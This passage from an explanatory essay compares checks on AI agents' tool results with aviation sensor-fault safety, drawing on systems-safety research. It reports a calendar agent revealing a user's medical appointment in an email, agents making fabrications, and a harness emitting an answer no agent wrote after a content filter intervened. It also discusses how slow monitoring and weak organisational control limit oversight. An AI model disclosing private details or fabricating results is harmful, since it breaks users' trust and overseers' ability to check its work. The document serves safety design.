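| The result can't contain instructions | Yes, if it is only a number | No | No, error messages can contain any text |

The count is the best case for the argument because the counts must add up exactly, and the harness can test this with a few extra queries. When a quarter of the tasks had a fault, SilentGuard answered 67% of all tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 24.6% without a safeguard. But the counts will also add up if the agent asks the wrong question, for example by counting customers who opened an account this year instead of those who bought something.

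The comparison is weakest when the tool result is a model's summary of a web page. The summary can be wrong because the page is wrong or because the model misread it, and these errors need different checks. Suppose a page says a museum opens on Mondays only in August, and the summary says it opens on Mondays. A harness could check that every name and date in the summary also appears on the page, but this summary would pass.

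A second model might detect the missing condition, but it would not detect that the museum had changed its hours since someone wrote the page, because both models receive the same text. Models also make many of the same mistakes. Pan and colleagues warn that a step that adds no new evidence only reprocesses the old evidence and may lose details. The lessons about independent sources and limited authority therefore apply to summaries much better than residuals or plausibility limits do. An agent could use the summary to suggest a visit, but check the museum's booking system before buying tickets.

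A test report can be an unreliable sensor when the agent writes both the code and the test, because one misunderstanding can affect both. This can happen even though a computer produces the report and the agent can repeat the test in seconds. Suppose a user asks for a discount on orders over $100. If the agent misunderstands this as $100 or more, it may write code that discounts an order of exactly $100 and a test that expects the discount. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code.

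Leveson writes in her column that tests can show only that software is consistent with its requirements, and she traces nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. More tests by the same agent would be like adding sensor vanes that the same workshop had miscalibrated.

A test report can be misleading in other ways that resemble sensor faults. It may describe an earlier version of the code, as a stuck sensor keeps reporting an old value. It may list no failures because no tests ran, much as a loose wire can make a speed sensor read zero. The harness can catch both problems by running the tests itself after the last change and counting how many ran. It can also add a bug to the code on purpose and run the tests again; if they still pass, they can't detect that bug.

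For important code, someone other than the agent should write some of the tests, using the user's original request, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The lesson about common causes applies directly here, although test reports and vanes otherwise have little in common.

### The systems-safety objection

Leveson and other systems-safety researchers have a broader objection to focusing on bad readings. In her column, Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when every component is perfectly reliable, usually because the components interact unsafely.

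Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent whose user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why, revealing the appointment. The calendar is accurate and the email tool works, so checking either tool's results would not prevent the disclosure. A rule against putting private calendar details in emails would prevent it.

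*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from research on human error. The person approach is to blame an individual for a mistake and respond with training or discipline. The system approach is to assume that people will make mistakes and to change their surroundings so that the mistakes do less harm. Teaching a model to notice bad tool results belongs to the person approach. Bellay and colleagues would still improve models, but they also want designers to work on the interface between the agent and the rest of the system. The paper reports no experiments, but the weak effect of warnings on agents supports its proposal.

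Wang and colleagues' failed runs also support the objection. Only eight of the 95 failures began in a tool interface or the outside environment, while 40 began with a wrong decision and 25 with a fabrication. That count of eight may be too low, because the annotator worked from logs, which may not record a silent fault. The tasks were mostly questions and programming exercises in closed test environments, so we can't infer from them how often business tools fail.

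One study found a clear case of interaction between a system's components. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In the dataset, 21 of those failures were labeled as some other agent's fault.

The organisation that runs the agents can also be part of the problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model a typical AI company with coding agents. The documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail, but not who writes and updates the rules they enforce. They identify someone who can expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who can reduce it. Real companies may have people in these roles whom the public documents don't mention.

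Carlucci and colleagues also question a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, so even a perfectly accurate alarm could come too late.

Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, because it adds complexity. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, added as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. Dulac and colleagues prefer removing the hazard or simplifying the design. By that reasoning, if an agent only needs to read a database, giving it no tool that can delete records is better than having three models vote on each deletion.

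Component checks are still needed. *System safety* (2018), a blog post about Leveson's work, quotes her as saying that accidents from component failures "are still included" in her approach. The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to identify what could make feedback wrong, including sensor failure or an attacker. It also covers readings that are correct but misleading, such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still sliding. Bellay and colleagues themselves recommend interfaces that allow "reasonableness checks" on an agent's outputs.

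The objection is therefore right that checking readings isn't enough, but checking them is still worthwhile. Boeing redesigned the 737 MAX to compare readings from the two vanes and to limit what MCAS can do.

### Whether designers can foresee every fault

In his December 2024 post, Hochstein uses aviation accidents to warn people who build automated software services. These services often respond to measurements without human help, and he suggests that their designers rarely ask what happens if the measurements are wrong. Besides Air France 447 and the 737 MAX, he discusses a Learjet 60 that overran a runway in South Carolina in 2008.

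The Learjet's underinflated tyres burst during take-off, and the pilots tried to stop by reversing the engines' thrust. The burst tyres had damaged sensors in the wheel well, so the control system treated reverse thrust as unsafe. It switched the engines to forward thrust while the pilots' levers were still set to reverse. The aircraft sped up, and four people died.

The engineers had designed this response as a safety feature, because reverse thrust in flight could make the aircraft hard to control. Hochstein doubts that designers can imagine every such combination. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a study of language models that respond to faults in industrial plants, partly supports him. Its simulation could test proposed responses only against faults that engineers had already modelled.

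Dulac and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a ship's designers don't need to predict every cause of sinking before they provide lifeboats. In the same way, a limit on how much an agent can refund works whether the error comes from a database, a web page or the model. But the Learjet accident shows that a general safeguard still depends on knowing which action is safe, because removing reverse thrust was disastrous on the runway, though it would have been safe in the air. Similarly, cancelling an agent's pending order could be harmless if the order is for office chairs but dangerous if it is for a hospital's medicine.

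Hochstein would rather put more effort into helping people understand what is happening when the signals don't make sense. He thinks people handle sensor problems better than automation does, though he accepts that they may be too slow in an emergency. The Learjet's pilots had only seconds, but many AI agents can wait for a person, so his advice may suit agents better than aircraft.
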